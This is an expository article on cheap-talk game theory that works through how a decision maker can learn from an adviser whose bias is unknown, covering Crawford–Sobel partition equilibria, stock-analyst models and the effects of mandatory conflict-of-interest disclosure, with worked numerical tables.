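# Strategic advice when the decision maker does not know the adviser's bias

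## The advice game when the bias is known

People making decisions often rely on someone who knows more than they do but wants something slightly different. For example, a salesperson knows which of two products suits a client better, but he may earn a higher commission on one of them. If the client knows about the commission, she can allow for it. Often she doesn't know whether one product pays him more, or which one. Chung and Harbaugh model this kind of salesperson in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*. What can the client learn from his advice when she does not know his motive?

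Game theorists usually start from the easier case, in which the decision maker knows the adviser's bias exactly. The standard model of this case comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), and most work on hidden biases changes one or two of the model's assumptions.

### Who knows what, and who moves when

In this game, an adviser knows the value of θ, a number between 0 and 1 called the state. The decision maker knows only that θ is equally likely to be any number in that range. He sends her a message, she chooses an action y, and the game ends. She wants y to equal θ, so her loss is (y − θ)². He wants y to equal θ + b, where b is his bias, so his loss is (y − θ − b)². If θ is the share of her savings that a client should put into a fund, then b = 0.2 means the adviser wants her to put in twenty percentage points more than is good for her.

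Neither player's loss depends directly on the message, nobody can check it, and it binds nobody. Economists call such messages cheap talk. Only the adviser knows θ. Both players know everything else about the game, so the decision maker knows b.

In an equilibrium, neither player wants to change strategy alone, and the decision maker's beliefs fit the adviser's strategy. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008) set out the conditions in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*. In every state, the adviser sends the message that brings him the best action, given how the decision maker responds to messages. After every message, she takes the action that is best given her beliefs about θ. She forms those beliefs from his strategy using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability after new evidence. With squared errors, her best action is the average value of θ given the message she has heard.

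The lower the decision maker's expected squared error, calculated before anyone knows the state, the better the advice. Without advice, she chooses 1/2 and loses 1/12 on average, or about 0.0833. If she learned θ exactly, she would lose nothing.

### Why honesty fails and intervals survive

Suppose the adviser always reports the state θ truthfully and the decision maker acts on his report. If his bias is b = 0.2 and he sees θ = 0.4, he wants her to choose 0.6, so he does better by reporting 0.6. If she expects this and subtracts 0.2 from every report, he reports 0.8 instead. Linear exaggeration, in which the adviser reports the state plus his bias, fails because he wants to add the bias again once she corrects for it. The same problem arises with any code that lets her work out θ exactly, because he can send the message meant for state θ + b and get the action he wants, as long as θ + b is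 a possible state.

Vaguer messages do better because they prevent the adviser from exaggerating slightly. Suppose there are only two messages, "low" and "high", which lead to two actions some distance apart. An adviser who wants slightly more than θ can only get more by saying "high". When θ is low enough, the higher action overshoots his ideal by more than the lower action falls short of it, so he truthfully says "low".

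Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium the adviser in effect divides the range of states into intervals and reports only which interval θ lies in. This is known as a partition equilibrium. The theorem is correct, but its original proof contained false statements, as Kono and Kandori (2021) showed with a counterexample in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*. They also supplied a correct proof.

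Sobel (2007), in the lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, gives a short argument that there can be only finitely many intervals when b is above zero. For any two actions that occur in equilibrium, there is a state t at which the adviser is indifferent between them, so his ideal action there, t + b, lies between the two. Above t he never chooses the lower action. The states that lead to the lower action therefore all lie at or below t, and so does the action, which is their average. By the same reasoning, the higher action lies at or above t. Since both t and t + b lie between the two actions, the actions must be at least b apart, and a range of length 1 can hold only finitely many actions spaced that far apart.

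With squared losses and a uniform state, the lengths of the intervals can be calculated exactly. At the border between two intervals the adviser is indifferent between the two resulting actions, which are the intervals' midpoints. His ideal action, which is b above the border, must therefore be halfway between them, so the upper interval must be 4b longer than the lower one. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, where language models play the adviser, give the remaining formulas. With N intervals, the first has length (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N, and the equilibrium exists only if this length is positive, so two intervals require b below 1/4 and three require b below 1/12.

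The decision maker's loss with N intervals is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is what she would lose if all N intervals had the same length, and the second is the price of their being unequal. (The formula follows from the adviser's expected payoff as Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar (2024), in *Communicating Bias*, state it: his loss is always hers plus b², because her action is right on average and he wants it b higher.)

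When b = 0.2, an equilibrium can have two intervals but not three. The first runs from 0 to 0.1 and the second from 0.1 to 1, which makes the second 0.8 longer. The decision maker chooses 0.05 when the adviser says "low" and 0.55 when he says "high". At the border, θ = 0.1, he would like 0.3, which is 0.25 away from either action, so he is indifferent between them, as equilibrium requires. Her expected loss is 1/48 + 0.04 ≈ 0.0608, compared with 0.0833 without advice. Nine times out of ten she hears "high" and learns only that θ is not in the bottom tenth. The rare "low" is very valuable to her, and she can believe it because it goes against his bias.

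The same calculation for other biases, taking the largest possible number of intervals each time, gives:

| Bias b | Intervals | Length of the longest | Her loss | Share of the no-advice loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.26 | 0.0033 | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.49 | 0.0132 | 84% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.0263 | 68% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.0352 | 58% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.0608 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1.00 | 0.0833 | 0% |

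Even when the bias is only one hundredth of the range of states, the decision maker can't tell states apart within an interval at the top that covers more than a quarter of the range. She still loses little from this or other small conflicts of interest in this game, but a bias of a quarter of the range makes the adviser useless.

This hurts the adviser too. At b = 0.2, his expected loss is 0.0608 + 0.04 = 0.1008. If he could commit, before learning θ, to reporting it truthfully, the decision maker would always choose θ and he would lose only 0.04. Cheap talk gives him no way to make that commitment, and he would want to break it once he had seen θ.

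For the salesperson's advice to be informative in this game, his preferred action must also depend on the state. A seller who wants the largest possible order whatever the client needs prefers the same message in every state, so, as Sobel points out, every state leads to the same action and his advice conveys nothing. An adviser whose bias is an offset from the truth, as in this game, still prefers a higher action when the state is higher. Chung and Harbaugh's salesperson has a different reason to be informative. He earns nothing if the client walks away, and praising one product lowers her opinion of the other.

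### Several equilibria, and the habit of picking one

Besides the two-interval equilibrium, the game at b = 0.2 has one in which the adviser sends messages unrelated to θ and the decision maker ignores them and chooses 1/2. Neither gains by deviating alone, because she learns nothing from his messages and he cannot influence her choice by changing them. This is called a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one, even when the adviser has no bias. In the survey *Learning from Experts*, Valsecchi (2018) describes the listener's low expectations as self-fulfilling and remarks that the result seems at odds with how much people use experts.

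If an equilibrium with N intervals exists, so does one with every smaller number of intervals. The claim that "a larger bias makes advice worse" is therefore ambiguous until one specifies which equilibrium is played at each bias. Researchers usually compare the equilibria with the most intervals, which they call the most informative. Crawford and Sobel justified this choice by showing that, under a further assumption that the uniform-quadratic game satisfies, both players prefer that equilibrium before the adviser learns the state. When these equilibria are compared, the decision maker's loss falls as the two players' preferences become more similar.

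Chen and colleagues find that reason weak. By the time the adviser speaks he knows θ, and in some states he would rather babble. With b = 0.2 these are the states between 0.075 and 0.325, a quarter of the range, where he prefers the babbling action of 0.5 to the action that follows either "low" or "high". The standard tests for ruling out implausible equilibria don't help either, because they restrict what a listener may believe after an unexpected message, and when messages are free one can always construct the equilibrium so that no message is unexpected.

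Chen and colleagues propose another test, which they call "no incentive to separate". An equilibrium passes if an adviser who sees the lowest possible state does not wish he could prove it. With b = 0.2 and θ = 0, he wants an action of 0.2. Proving the state would lead to an action of 0, which misses by 0.2. Babbling leads to an action of 0.5, which misses by 0.3, so he would rather prove the state, and babbling fails. The equilibrium with two intervals leads to an action of 0.05, which misses by only 0.15, so it passes. Chen and colleagues prove that in the uniform-quadratic game only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes.

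Their main argument for the test is based on disturbing the game slightly, either by letting a few advisers always tell the truth and a few listeners always believe what they are told, or by adding a small penalty for lying. As the disturbance shrinks away, the remaining equilibria in which messages rise with the state all pass the test. Considering only such equilibria is a natural restriction, but a significant one. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) also restricts players to such strategies, and reaches a single informative equilibrium in two other ways, by eliminating dominated strategies one after another and by letting the players adjust step by step to each other's last move. Together these results make the usual practice a reasonable convention for games with a known bias. It is still a convention, because if two players are stuck in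 babbling, neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

### Three ways of not knowing the bias

So far the decision maker has known the adviser's bias, b, but in the shop she doesn't. *Communication Breakdown* (Rush, Smirnov and Wait, 2010) extends the 1982 game to an uncertain bias because an expert's motives are often unclear. The decision maker's ignorance can take three forms, which different models address.

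The decision maker may not know whether the adviser is biased. In Sobel's 1985 model, which Valsecchi summarises, the adviser is either a "friend" or an "enemy", and the decision maker cannot tell which. A client who does not know whether her salesperson is on commission is in much the same position.

The decision maker may instead be sure that the adviser is biased but not know by how much. In Karakoç's (2022) *Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases*, experts are either moderately or extremely biased, and only they know which.

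Finally, she may not know the direction of the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give the example of a patient whose doctor may be conservative and prescribe too little, or may want him to spend more on treatment than he needs to. Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, model advisers who may be biased in opposite directions and find that forcing them to reveal their bias can leave both the adviser and the decision maker worse off.

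When the decision maker knows the adviser's bias b, she can account for it in choosing her action after each message. She can't do this when she doesn't know b. Suppose the adviser is aligned, meaning that his bias is zero, with probability p = 1/2, and otherwise has a bias of 0.2. Suppose also that an aligned adviser reports θ and a biased one reports θ + 0.2. If she hears 0.7, the state is 0.7 if he is aligned and 0.5 if he is biased, so her best action is 0.6, which is wrong by 0.1 in either case. If she hears 0.1, she knows that he is aligned, since a biased adviser never reports less than 0.2. If she hears 1.1, she knows that he is biased, since an aligned adviser never reports more than 1. Each message therefore gives her information about both the state and the adviser, and what she infers about one depends on what she believes about the other.

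The problem gets worse because both kinds of adviser will respond to how the decision maker reads them. If an aligned adviser sees 0.7 and says so, her suspicion leads her to choose 0.6. He wants 0.7, so he has a reason to exaggerate and say 0.8, even though he has no conflict of interest. Chung and Harbaugh's salesperson has a related incentive in the opposite direction. If the client suspects him of pushing one product, she discounts a recommendation for it. A salesperson who earns the same on both products therefore does better by recommending the other one, even when it is worse for her.

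The decision maker could first ask the adviser about his bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add this stage to the game. Before learning θ, the adviser says which of two possible biases he has, and the decision maker may respond with a finer or coarser set of intervals. They find no equilibrium in pure strategies (those without deliberate randomising) in which a lone adviser reports his bias truthfully and she then uses his advice. If both answers lead to equally fine intervals, the more biased adviser claims to be the less biased one, because she then chooses higher actions. She can offer finer intervals as a reward for admitting the larger bias, but any reward large enough to keep him honest also leads the less biased adviser to claim the larger bias. With only one adviser, she therefore has to rely on what his messages about the state reveal. Truthful answers about bias become possible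 when two advisers compete for the job.

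## Models in which the adviser may be aligned or biased upward

An investor reading a stock analyst's report often can't tell whether the analyst wants her to make a good decision or just buy. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, study what she can learn from such reports when there are two types of analyst. In the working-paper version, Morgan and Stocken (1998) call an analyst "unbiased" if his incentives match the investor's and "biased" if they don't.

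They report that any doubt about the analyst's incentives prevents him from passing on everything he knows, and that rating systems with a few categories, like those that brokerages use, arise as equilibria. They also find that an aligned analyst can credibly convey bad news under certain conditions but can never credibly convey good news.

All three findings also appear in the uniform game from the previous section, where the arithmetic is simple. Let the adviser be aligned with probability p and otherwise have a positive bias b. The decision maker knows p and b, but not whether the adviser is aligned.

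A bias of this kind could come from a commission. Blanes i Vidal (2003), in *Credibility and Cheap Talk of Securities Analysts*, uses a payoff from Morgan and Stocken. The biased analyst gains 2b for each unit increase in the investor's action y and loses (y − θ)² for the harm that a bad action does to his record. Multiplying out (y − θ − b)² shows that he ranks actions the same way as the adviser in the previous section.

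### Two ratings, "sell" and "buy"

Suppose b = 0.6 and p = 0.5. If the decision maker knew that the adviser had a bias of 0.6, his advice would be worthless, because babbling is the only equilibrium when a known bias is 0.25 or more. Here his advice can have value because he may be aligned.

In one equilibrium with two messages, the aligned adviser says "sell" when θ is below some cutoff c and "buy" when it is above. The biased adviser always says "buy".

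After "sell", the decision maker knows that the adviser is aligned and that θ lies between 0 and c, so she chooses c/2. "Buy" can come from an aligned adviser who has seen a state above c, with weight p(1 − c) and average state (1 + c)/2. It can also come from a biased adviser in any state, with weight 1 − p and average state 1/2. Her best action after "buy" is the weighted average of the two,

(1 − pc²) / (2(1 − pc)).

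The aligned adviser is indifferent at the border, so c lies halfway between the two actions, and the action after "buy" must be 3c/2. Setting the two expressions for the action after "buy" equal gives 2pc² − 3c + 1 = 0. With p = 0.5, c = (3 − √5)/2 ≈ 0.382, and the actions are 0.191 after "sell" and 0.573 after "buy".

The biased adviser has no reason to deviate, because even at θ = 0 he wants 0.6, which is much closer to 0.573 than to 0.191. In general, he always says "buy" if b is at least c, the midpoint between the two actions.

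The decision maker's overall expected loss is 0.0608, compared with 0.0833 without advice. This is almost exactly what she would lose with an adviser whose bias she knew to be 0.2. Her expected loss is 0.0329 if the adviser is aligned and 0.0887 if he is biased. A biased adviser leaves her worse off than no adviser because his "buy" carries no information but still moves her from 0.5 to 0.573. She follows the advice anyway because she can't tell which type of adviser she has. After hearing "buy", she thinks there is a 38% chance that he is aligned.

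### Why good news doesn't get through

An aligned adviser who sees θ = 0.9 would like an action of 0.9 but gets 0.573. Adding a "strong buy" rating wouldn't help him, because if it led to a higher action, the biased adviser would use it too.

The same problem arises in every equilibrium of this game. Let Y be the highest action that any message leads to. A biased adviser who sees a state above Y − b wants an action above Y, so he sends a message that leads to Y. The decision maker chooses Y because it is the average state among advisers who send such a message. Some of them are biased advisers who have seen states well below 1, so Y must be less than 1. Aligned advisers who see states between Y and 1 also want an action above Y, but Y is the highest they can get. The decision maker therefore chooses Y in all of those states, however small the chance of bias.

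At the bottom of the range, by contrast, the decision maker can believe the adviser. When b = 0.6, a biased adviser never wants an action below 0.6, so he has no reason to send a message that leads to a low one. An adviser who sends such a message therefore shows that he is aligned.

### Bad news in full detail

If only aligned advisers send low messages, those messages can be precise. In a finer equilibrium, the aligned adviser names the exact state whenever θ is below some border t and says "buy" above it. The biased adviser still always says "buy".

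The action after "buy" follows the same formula as before, with t in place of c. The aligned adviser's choice at the border is different, however, because he can now get an action of almost exactly t by naming a number just below it. If "buy" led to anything other than t, an adviser who saw a state slightly above t would do better to name such a number. The action after "buy" must therefore equal t itself, which gives pt² − 2t + 1 = 0 and

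t = (1 − √(1 − p)) / p.

With p = 0.5, t is 0.586.

The decision maker errs only after "buy". Her expected loss is (1 − t)³/3 with an aligned adviser and (t³ + (1 − t)³)/3 with a biased one. Weighting these losses by p and 1 − p and using the equation for t gives an overall expected loss of (1 − t)²/3. In the example this is 0.0572, slightly lower than the 0.0608 from two ratings.

The equilibrium exists only if b is at least t, so a strong bias allows it and a moderate one rules it out. An adviser can now get any action between 0 and t by naming that number. When b is at least t, the biased adviser wants t or more even at θ = 0, so he says "buy" in every state. But if b is 0.5 and t is above 0.55, a biased adviser who sees θ = 0.05 wants 0.55 and can get it by saying "0.55". The decision maker would then hear "0.55" both from aligned advisers who had seen 0.55 and from biased advisers who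 had seen 0.05, so she would stop taking it literally.

Coarser ratings are possible at smaller biases. With p still at 0.5, suppose an aligned adviser says "sell" below 0.232, "hold" between 0.232 and 0.465, and "buy" above 0.465, while a biased adviser always says "buy". This is an equilibrium if b is at least 0.465, and the loss is 0.0585. A bias of 0.5 therefore allows three ratings even though it rules out exact reporting of bad news. This is one way the broad categories in Morgan and Stocken's second finding can arise in this game without anyone imposing them.

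The decision maker's loss also depends on how likely the adviser is to be aligned. The values in this table hold when b is at least t:

| Probability of an aligned adviser, p | Highest state revealed exactly, t | Loss with exact bad news | Loss with "sell" and "buy" only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.536 | 0.0718 | 0.0732 |
| 0.50 | 0.586 | 0.0572 | 0.0608 |
| 0.75 | 0.667 | 0.0370 | 0.0447 |
| 0.90 | 0.760 | 0.0192 | 0.0318 |
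| 0.99 | 0.909 | 0.0028 | 0.0221 |

Even a 1% chance of bias prevents an aligned adviser from communicating differences among the top 9% of states. This share shrinks slowly, roughly with the square root of the probability of bias. The decision maker still loses little, since at p = 0.99 the finer equilibrium removes 97% of the loss she would incur without advice. Morgan and Stocken's first finding rules out perfect communication, but communication in this game can still be nearly perfect.

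When the bias is small, the biased adviser also sends low messages. The adviser in the previous section was equally likely to be aligned or to have a bias of 0.2. With that adviser, one equilibrium has two ratings. The aligned adviser says "sell" below 0.409, and the biased one says it below 0.209. The decision maker chooses 0.171 after "sell" and 0.647 after the other rating, and her loss is 0.0348. About a third of "sell" ratings come from a biased adviser, so she can no longer infer from "sell" that her adviser is aligned.

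### When there is no lowest state

In the finer equilibrium the adviser can reveal low states because the state is never below 0, so a biased adviser never wants an action below b. Blanes i Vidal objects to Morgan and Stocken on this basis. He describes an equilibrium of theirs in which an aligned adviser can't convey any state higher than the lowest possible state plus the biased adviser's bias. He argues that these states make up very little of the range in most real cases, and that there are none if the state has no lower limit.

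He considers an unlimited range realistic both for earnings per share, which he studies, and for future share prices, Morgan and Stocken's own example. The fact that a share price can't fall below zero barely weakens the objection. If a biased analyst wants investors to overvalue a share by two dollars, an aligned one could reveal exact values only up to two dollars, which is no use for a share that trades at forty.

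In Blanes i Vidal's model, θ is the analyst's private news about a company's earnings, measured relative to the market consensus. It follows a normal distribution centred on zero, so it has no lowest or highest value. The analyst issues a forecast m, also relative to the consensus, and the investor then chooses an action y, which she wants to match θ. With probability 1 − p, the analyst is biased and wants y to equal θ + b.

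With probability p the analyst is honest, meaning that he always reports m = θ, even if he knows that the decision maker will discount it. An aligned adviser would instead say whatever leads to the best action for her. Blanes i Vidal justifies the assumption of honesty by a code of ethics or fear of punishment. His example is Henry Blodget, a star analyst whose private e-mails contradicted his public ratings, and who was fined $4 million and barred from the securities industry for life.

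### Why the response bends and then goes flat

An investor who hears the forecast m has two ways to read it. If the analyst is honest, the news is m. If he is biased, the news is some lower value x, the one at which a biased analyst would send m. Her best action is a weighted average of the two readings,

y = w·m + (1 − w)·x, where w = pφ(m) / (pφ(m) + (1 − p)φ(x)).

Here φ is the height of the bell curve, which measures how common each value of the news is. Blanes i Vidal calls the weight w the credibility of the forecast.

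A biased analyst whose news is θ tries to choose m so that y = θ + b. Substituting this into the formula, with x equal to his actual news, gives

m − θ = b/w.

If the investor believed the biased adviser completely, he would add b to his news. If she gave his forecast a credibility of one half, he would have to add 2b to get the same result.

Pessimistic forecasts are highly credible, and credibility falls as forecasts become more optimistic. A biased analyst would issue a very pessimistic forecast only if his news were far worse than the forecast, and news that bad is extremely rare, so such a forecast almost certainly comes from an honest analyst. The investor has more reason to suspect an optimistic forecast, because a biased analyst can issue one after ordinary news, while an honest analyst would need unusually good news.

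The biased analyst exaggerates more when his news is better, because he has to make up for lost credibility. The decision maker knows this, so she discounts optimistic forecasts more heavily, and he has to exaggerate even more. His forecast rises faster and faster with his news, so her response curve is concave, rising more and more slowly with his forecast.

For a numerical example, measure everything in standard deviations of the news, and let b = 2 and p = 0.7. Solving Blanes i Vidal's conditions gives the following for a biased analyst:

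| His news θ | His forecast m | Exaggeration m − θ | Credibility w | Her action y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | −0.98 | 2.02 | 99% | −1.00 |
| −2.50 | −0.46 | 2.04 | 98% | −0.50 |
| −2.00 | 0.12 | 2.12 | 94% | 0.00 |
| −1.75 | 0.46 | 2.21 | 91% | 0.25 |
| −1.47 | 1.03 | 2.50 | 80% | 0.53 |

Her action rises by about 0.95 for each unit of increase in the forecast between the first two rows, but by only about 0.5 between the last two.

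Exaggeration works only up to a point, because a higher forecast raises the literal reading m but also reduces the weight she gives it. Once the biased analyst's news is better than about −1.4, no forecast solves the equation, so he can't get the action he wants by exaggerating further. Blanes i Vidal proves that, for this reason, no equilibrium exists in which the response keeps rising over the whole range.

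In the equilibrium he calls the most responsive, the curve stops rising at a cutoff. In the example, the cutoff is a forecast of 1.03, and the investor responds to every higher forecast with the action 0.53. A biased analyst whose news is better than −1.47, which happens 93% of the time, picks at random among the forecasts above the cutoff. He must randomise so that the average state behind each of these forecasts is exactly 0.53, because otherwise the investor would not treat them alike. An honest analyst with news of 2 forecasts 2 and also gets 0.53. Again, an unbiased adviser can't get good news across, even though the range in this model has no top or bottom.

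### What more suspicion does

Blanes i Vidal also shows that the rising part of the curve becomes less steep as the investor grows more suspicious. At every level of his news, a biased analyst has to exaggerate more when she trusts him less, and she discounts his forecasts accordingly. Solving the same example with a 10% chance of bias as well as a 30% chance gives these responses:

| Forecast | Response, 10% chance of bias | Response, 30% chance of bias |
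|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.00 | −1.02 |
| 0 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 1.03 | 0.53 |

An investor who suspects an analyst is biased upward responds to a bad forecast almost as she would without that suspicion, but only half as strongly to a very good one. The model therefore predicts that investors react more to bad news than to good, and that the gap is wider for analysts they distrust. Blanes i Vidal tests these predictions on earnings forecasts.

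Other explanations of optimistic forecasts predict differently shaped responses from investors. If every analyst were overoptimistic by the same amount b without realising it, investors would subtract b, and the response would be a straight line. If only some analysts were, the response would flatten for a while and then steepen again. An analyst who isn't trying to manipulate anyone never adds more than b, so a rational investor never subtracts more than b, and at very high forecasts she subtracts nearly all of b. With b = 2 and p = 0.7, she would respond to a forecast of 4 with an action of about 2, compared with 0.53 in the strategic equilibrium. Responses to very optimistic forecasts therefore distinguish unwitting overoptimism from deliberate manipulation better than evidence that investors discount good news.

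Blanes i Vidal acknowledges that the equilibrium exists only for some values of the bias, the suspicion and the spread of the news. The conditions that fix the cutoff may have no solution, and biased analysts may have no way to randomise that makes all high forecasts equally uninformative. The first problem is serious. If the bias in the example is one standard deviation of the news instead of two, with p still at 0.7, no cutoff satisfies the conditions. So while Morgan and Stocken's revealing range is tiny when the bias is small relative to the range of states, Blanes i Vidal's equilibrium may not exist at all when the bias is not large relative to the spread of the news.

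The assumption that an aligned analyst reports honestly is the other weak point. Blanes i Vidal offers only his belief that the results would stay qualitatively the same if such an analyst chose his words strategically. A strategic aligned analyst would not report truthfully if the investor followed the response curve in the example. With news of 0, he would get an action of −0.10 by telling the truth and 0 by forecasting 0.12, so he would exaggerate slightly for the investor's good. The investor would then have to reinterpret the forecasts, and the whole curve would change.

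Low states can also be easier to infer than high ones when the decision maker knows the adviser's bias. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, lying reduces the adviser's utility, and each further step away from the truth reduces it by more than the last. In the equilibria the paper focuses on, advisers who see low states reveal them, while advisers who see high states pool. An investor who learns more from bad news than from good may therefore still know exactly how her adviser is biased.

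### When the bias can take any value in a range

Assuming only two types of adviser simplifies the calculation, but an investor may have no particular number in mind for the bias. Dimitrakas and Sarafidis studied uncertainty about its size in 2005. *Clearly Biased Experts* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2008) reports that their work and Morgan and Stocken's both show that revealing the bias can hurt communication in such cases. The next section compares communication when the bias is revealed and when it is not.

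Suppose now that the bias b in the uniform game is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, independently of θ. An adviser says "sell" whenever his ideal action θ + b is below m, the midpoint between the two actions. The average state among advisers who say "sell" is m/3, so the action after "sell" is m/3 and the action after "buy" must be 5m/3. Bayes' rule then gives 4m³ − 10m + 3 = 0, so m is about 0.312 and the two actions are about 0.104 and 0.520.

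The decision maker's loss is 0.0753. She hears "sell" only about 5% of the time, so the gain over having no advice is small. Still, an adviser with a known bias of 0.5, the average in this example, would not reduce her loss at all. She gains here because a few advisers have biases low enough to make "sell" possible, even though she doesn't know which advisers they are.

When very small biases are possible but a bias of exactly zero has probability zero, advisers no longer report bad news exactly and instead use broad categories. Suppose the decision maker took every number in some low interval literally. Every adviser whose state and bias add up to 0.2 would then report 0.2. The average state among them is only 0.1, so she would be wrong to choose 0.2. The same is true of any other number in the interval. Exact reporting worked in the two-type game because the adviser's bias was exactly zero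 with positive probability.

Consulting a second adviser doesn't always help when the size of the bias is unknown. In Karakoç's model, where each adviser has only part of the information, the decision maker may do better to consult one adviser than two if she is worried enough about extremely biased ones.

Raising the cost of lying also has mixed effects. *Truth and Deception* (2026) extends a model of costly lying to the case where the sender's benefit from misleading his audience is uncertain, so his hidden motive adds noise to his reports. A higher cost of lying makes the reports depend less on that motive, which can make them more informative. But it also increases the noise from imprecise language, so the reports can become more or less informative overall.

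## Models in which the direction of the bias is unknown, and what disclosure does

Governments often deal with hidden conflicts of interest by requiring disclosure. In the United States, the Physician Payments Sunshine Act requires companies that make drugs and medical devices to report their payments to doctors. The Securities and Exchange Commission issues guidance that investment advisers should disclose their conflicts to clients. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) gives both examples and the usual argument for such rules, that clients who know about a conflict can make better-informed decisions.

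Li and Madarász examine that argument in a cheap-talk model by comparing two regimes. Under mandatory disclosure, the decision maker learns the adviser's bias before he speaks, so they play the game with a known bias. Under nondisclosure, she can learn about his bias only from what he says. Li and Madarász find that in many cases both parties do better under nondisclosure. Hiding the bias lets the more biased type of adviser communicate more precisely, and may do the same for the less biased type if the types are biased in opposite directions.

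### Equal and opposite biases

In the uniform game, suppose a client is deciding what fraction θ of her savings to put into shares, with the rest going into bonds. Her adviser earns more on one of the two, so his bias is +b or −b, each with probability 1/2, and only he knows which.

With two messages, "low" and "high", the two actions are the same distance from 1/2 on either side because the game is symmetric. An adviser says "high" if his ideal action is above 1/2, so one biased upward switches from "low" to "high" at θ = 1/2 − b, and one biased downward switches at θ = 1/2 + b.

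After "low", the decision maker knows that the state is between 0 and 1/2 − b if the adviser is biased upward, and between 0 and 1/2 + b if he is biased downward. Weighting the midpoints of these two intervals by their lengths gives an average state of

(1/2 − b)²/2 + (1/2 + b)²/2 = 1/4 + b².

She chooses this after "low" and, by symmetry, 3/4 − b² after "high". Her action always equals the average state given the message, so advice reduces her expected squared error by exactly the variance of her actions. The two messages are equally likely, and each action is 1/4 − b² away from 1/2, so her loss is

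1/12 − (1/4 − b²)².

At b = 0.2, the advisers switch messages at 0.3 and 0.7, and the decision maker chooses 0.29 or 0.71. Her loss is 0.0392. Mandatory disclosure would raise it to 0.0608, because an adviser known to be biased downward communicates as badly as one known to be biased upward.

The adviser gains even more, with an expected loss of 0.0456 compared with 0.1008 under disclosure. He benefits because the client's decisions are more accurate and because he can shift them in the direction he prefers. If his bias is upward, the client's actions are 0.084 above the state on average, whereas a client who knew the bias would correct for it and choose actions that equal the state on average.

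At b = 0.3, mandatory disclosure ends all communication, and the decision maker loses 0.0833, compared with 0.0577 if the bias stays hidden. With a hidden bias, the two-message equilibrium is informative for any b below 1/2, which is twice the limit for communication when the decision maker knows the bias.

Li and Madarász call an equilibrium like this one conflict-hiding, because advisers with different biases use the same messages. The client can infer something about the bias from "low", which comes from a downward-biased adviser 70% of the time at b = 0.2, but can never be certain of it. An equilibrium in which some messages identify the adviser's type is conflict-revealing. In the previous section, for example, a client who saw a "sell" rating could be sure that the adviser was aligned when the only alternative was a strong upward bias.

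### Why opposite distortions cancel

When the decision maker knows that the adviser is biased upward, she discounts his messages. He would exaggerate to offset the discount unless his high messages were vague.

When the decision maker doesn't know the direction of the adviser's bias, she has no reason to discount his advice. Suppose she learns that his ideal action is 0.5 and that the size of his bias, b, is 0.2. The state is 0.3 if he is biased upward and 0.7 if he is biased downward. The two states are equally likely, so her best action is 0.5, which is also what he wants. Because she doesn't discount his advice, he has no reason to exaggerate.

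Away from the ends of the range, a message's meaning depends only on the average bias of the advisers who might have sent it. Each interval must be longer than the one below it by four times that average, which is zero here, so the intervals are equal in length. But the decision maker can't tell which way she is being misled, and her errors of b in either direction add b², the variance of the bias, to her loss. Disclosure removes those errors but restores the adviser's incentive to exaggerate.

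### More than two messages

Since the intervals no longer have to grow, nothing limits their number. These are the losses at b = 0.2:

| Messages | Decision maker's loss | Adviser's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0392 | 0.0456 |
| 3 | 0.0329 | 0.0312 |
| 4 | 0.0311 | 0.0264 |
| 10 | 0.0296 | 0.0220 |
| Unlimited | 0.0293 | 0.0213 |

In the unlimited case, the adviser names his ideal action, and the decision maker carries it out if it is between b and 1 − b. If he wants less than b, she chooses b. An upward-biased adviser never wants less than b, so an adviser who does must be biased downward and have seen a state between 0 and 2b. The average of those states is b, so b is her best action.

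Her loss is easy to calculate. An upward-biased adviser who sees a state below 1 − 2b gets his ideal action, so she is wrong by exactly b, which contributes b²(1 − 2b). In higher states he gets 1 − b, and her errors are spread evenly between −b and b, which contributes 2b × b²/3. The total is

b² − 4b³/3,

and it is the same for a downward-biased adviser. The adviser ends up better off than if he could commit to telling the truth, since he would then lose b², or 0.04 in this example.

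The next table compares the two regimes at different biases. Under disclosure, it uses the equilibrium with the most intervals.

| Size of bias b | Disclosed | Hidden, two messages | Hidden, unlimited messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.0132 | 0.0216 | 0.0015 |
| 0.08 | 0.0263 | 0.0240 | 0.0057 |
| 0.12 | 0.0352 | 0.0278 | 0.0121 |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0392 | 0.0293 |
| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.0577 | 0.0540 |
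| 0.40 | 0.0833 | 0.0752 | 0.0747 |

With unlimited messages, hiding the direction of the bias gives a lower loss than disclosing it at every bias b below 1/2. When a known bias allows N ≥ 2 intervals, their unequal lengths add b²(N² − 1)/3 to the loss, which is at least b², while the total loss under hiding, b² − 4b³/3, is always less than b². When a known bias allows only babbling, the loss under disclosure is 1/12, and the loss under hiding stays below 1/12 until b reaches 1/2.

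### Unequal odds and unequal sizes

The unlimited equilibrium exists only when the adviser is equally likely to be biased in either direction, because otherwise the average bias is not zero and the intervals have to grow again. But the advantage of hiding the direction of the bias shrinks gradually as the odds become less even. With b = 0.2 and two messages, the decision maker's loss is 0.0392 at even odds, 0.0425 when the probability of upward bias is 75%, 0.0493 when it is 90%, and 0.0608 when it is certain, the same as under disclosure.

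This agrees with *To Disclose or Not to Disclose* (Li 2003), an earlier model in which the decision maker does not know the direction of the adviser's bias. In that model, disclosing the bias never benefits the decision maker or the adviser, and the decision maker does better when the bias is smaller or its two possible directions are closer to equally likely.

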